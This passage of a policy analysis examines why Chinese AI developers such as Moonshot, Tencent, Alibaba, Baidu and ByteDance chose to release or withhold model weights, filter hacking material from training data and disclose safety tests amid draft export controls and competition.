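- Companies would file basic, general-purpose open models with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Companies would in principle not open technology that bears directly on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

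Huang Li, another scholar, would go further and ban the release of weights that could help someone find system vulnerabilities. Read literally, his proposal would have prevented Tencent from publishing Hy4, which it trained to work on such vulnerabilities. These proposals come from academics, but by late July a state television commentary account was explaining the tiered idea to the public.

The government published draft export controls in October, the week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline saying that the draft did not mean the end of open weights.

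The companies' filters match only half of this draft. They removed offensive material, which fits the proposed ban, but kept training on flaws, which helps with the restricted activity. Moonshot could not have retrained a model in a week in any case. The talks since June are a more likely influence than the draft, because a company that expects limits on open models has reason to show it can manage the risk itself. Closing Qwen4-Max would not exempt it from rules that also cover closed models, but Alibaba could comply by blocking foreign users, which Tencent can no longer do with Hy4.

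Revenue best explains the companies' decisions about whether to release model weights. Webster thinks Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed because its large cloud business has enough computers to serve its own users and can sell them other services. The same reasoning applies to Qwen4-Max. Tencent also has a large cloud business, so this reasoning alone doesn't explain its decision about Hy4.

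Tencent may have released Hy4 openly because it was behind. It admitted a large gap between Hy4 and the best closed models, and its market value had fallen by about 35% in 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型Hy4*, which combined Tencent's announcement with a Bloomberg report. Few customers will pay extra for exclusive access to a model that is not among the best, but many developers will try a good one they can download. Tencent can also earn money from WorkBuddy whether or not Hy4 is open. If this explanation is right, Tencent may close its models once they catch up.

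### Whether rivalry raised the safeguards

Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced similar cybersecurity filters within 24 days. Tencent and Alibaba had almost certainly begun filtering before they heard about Moonshot's results. Tencent launched Hy4 only 11 days after Moonshot's announcement, too soon to have filtered the data and retrained a model of that size. Alibaba had 23 days, or 18 counting to its preview on 11 November.

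Rivalry could still have affected what the companies said. A company that has quietly filtered its data has more reason to say so once a competitor has made headlines by announcing its own filtering, because silence starts to look like neglect. Such disclosure would be useful even if it changed no model, because outsiders can test a public claim and the company will find it awkward to drop the practice in its next release.

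Moonshot published a comparison with an unfiltered version, and Tencent published a system card. Alibaba, the last of the three, provided less evidence, reporting its test result as a general conclusion. One would expect the opposite if the companies were competing to appear safest. Alibaba may have felt less pressure to publish more because its model was closed.

The safeguards they chose also put them at little competitive disadvantage. In the race model described earlier, every precaution slows a team down, but filtering causes little delay because a company has to clean its data anyway and can filter it while preparing other parts of the model. Filtering may lower the score on hacking tests, but the companies advertise their models for office work and programming. Companies seem able to take precautions of this kind while competing. Delaying a launch by a month for outside testing would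 be much harder to do under competition, and none of the three is known to have done it.

Sunil and Baptista note that Chinese companies have recently shown signs of investing more in safety despite cutthroat competition at home. The evidence fits a shared response to frightening events and expected regulation at least as well as it fits a response to rivalry. Rivalry may have led more companies to talk about safeguards, and it did not stop companies from adding safeguards.

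### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, released in the same two weeks, is the clearest exception. Baidu is not known to have announced that it filtered hacking material for the model or tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

This matters more because Baidu also published the raw model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Filtering the training data is almost the only protection a developer can build into such a model. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is also much smaller than Hy4 and so cheaper to alter. It may be too weak to help a serious attacker, and Baidu could publish test results to show this. Tencent released a raw version of Hy4 flash on 18 November, and the same concern applies unless Tencent also filtered that smaller model's training data.

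ByteDance is harder to judge. It released Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the release could not have been a response to the events that probably influenced the other companies. No tests for frontier risks are known to have been published with it. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and it has since set up its data and safety department and its Alignment & Preparedness team. Its next flagship will be the first that these groups could have influenced.
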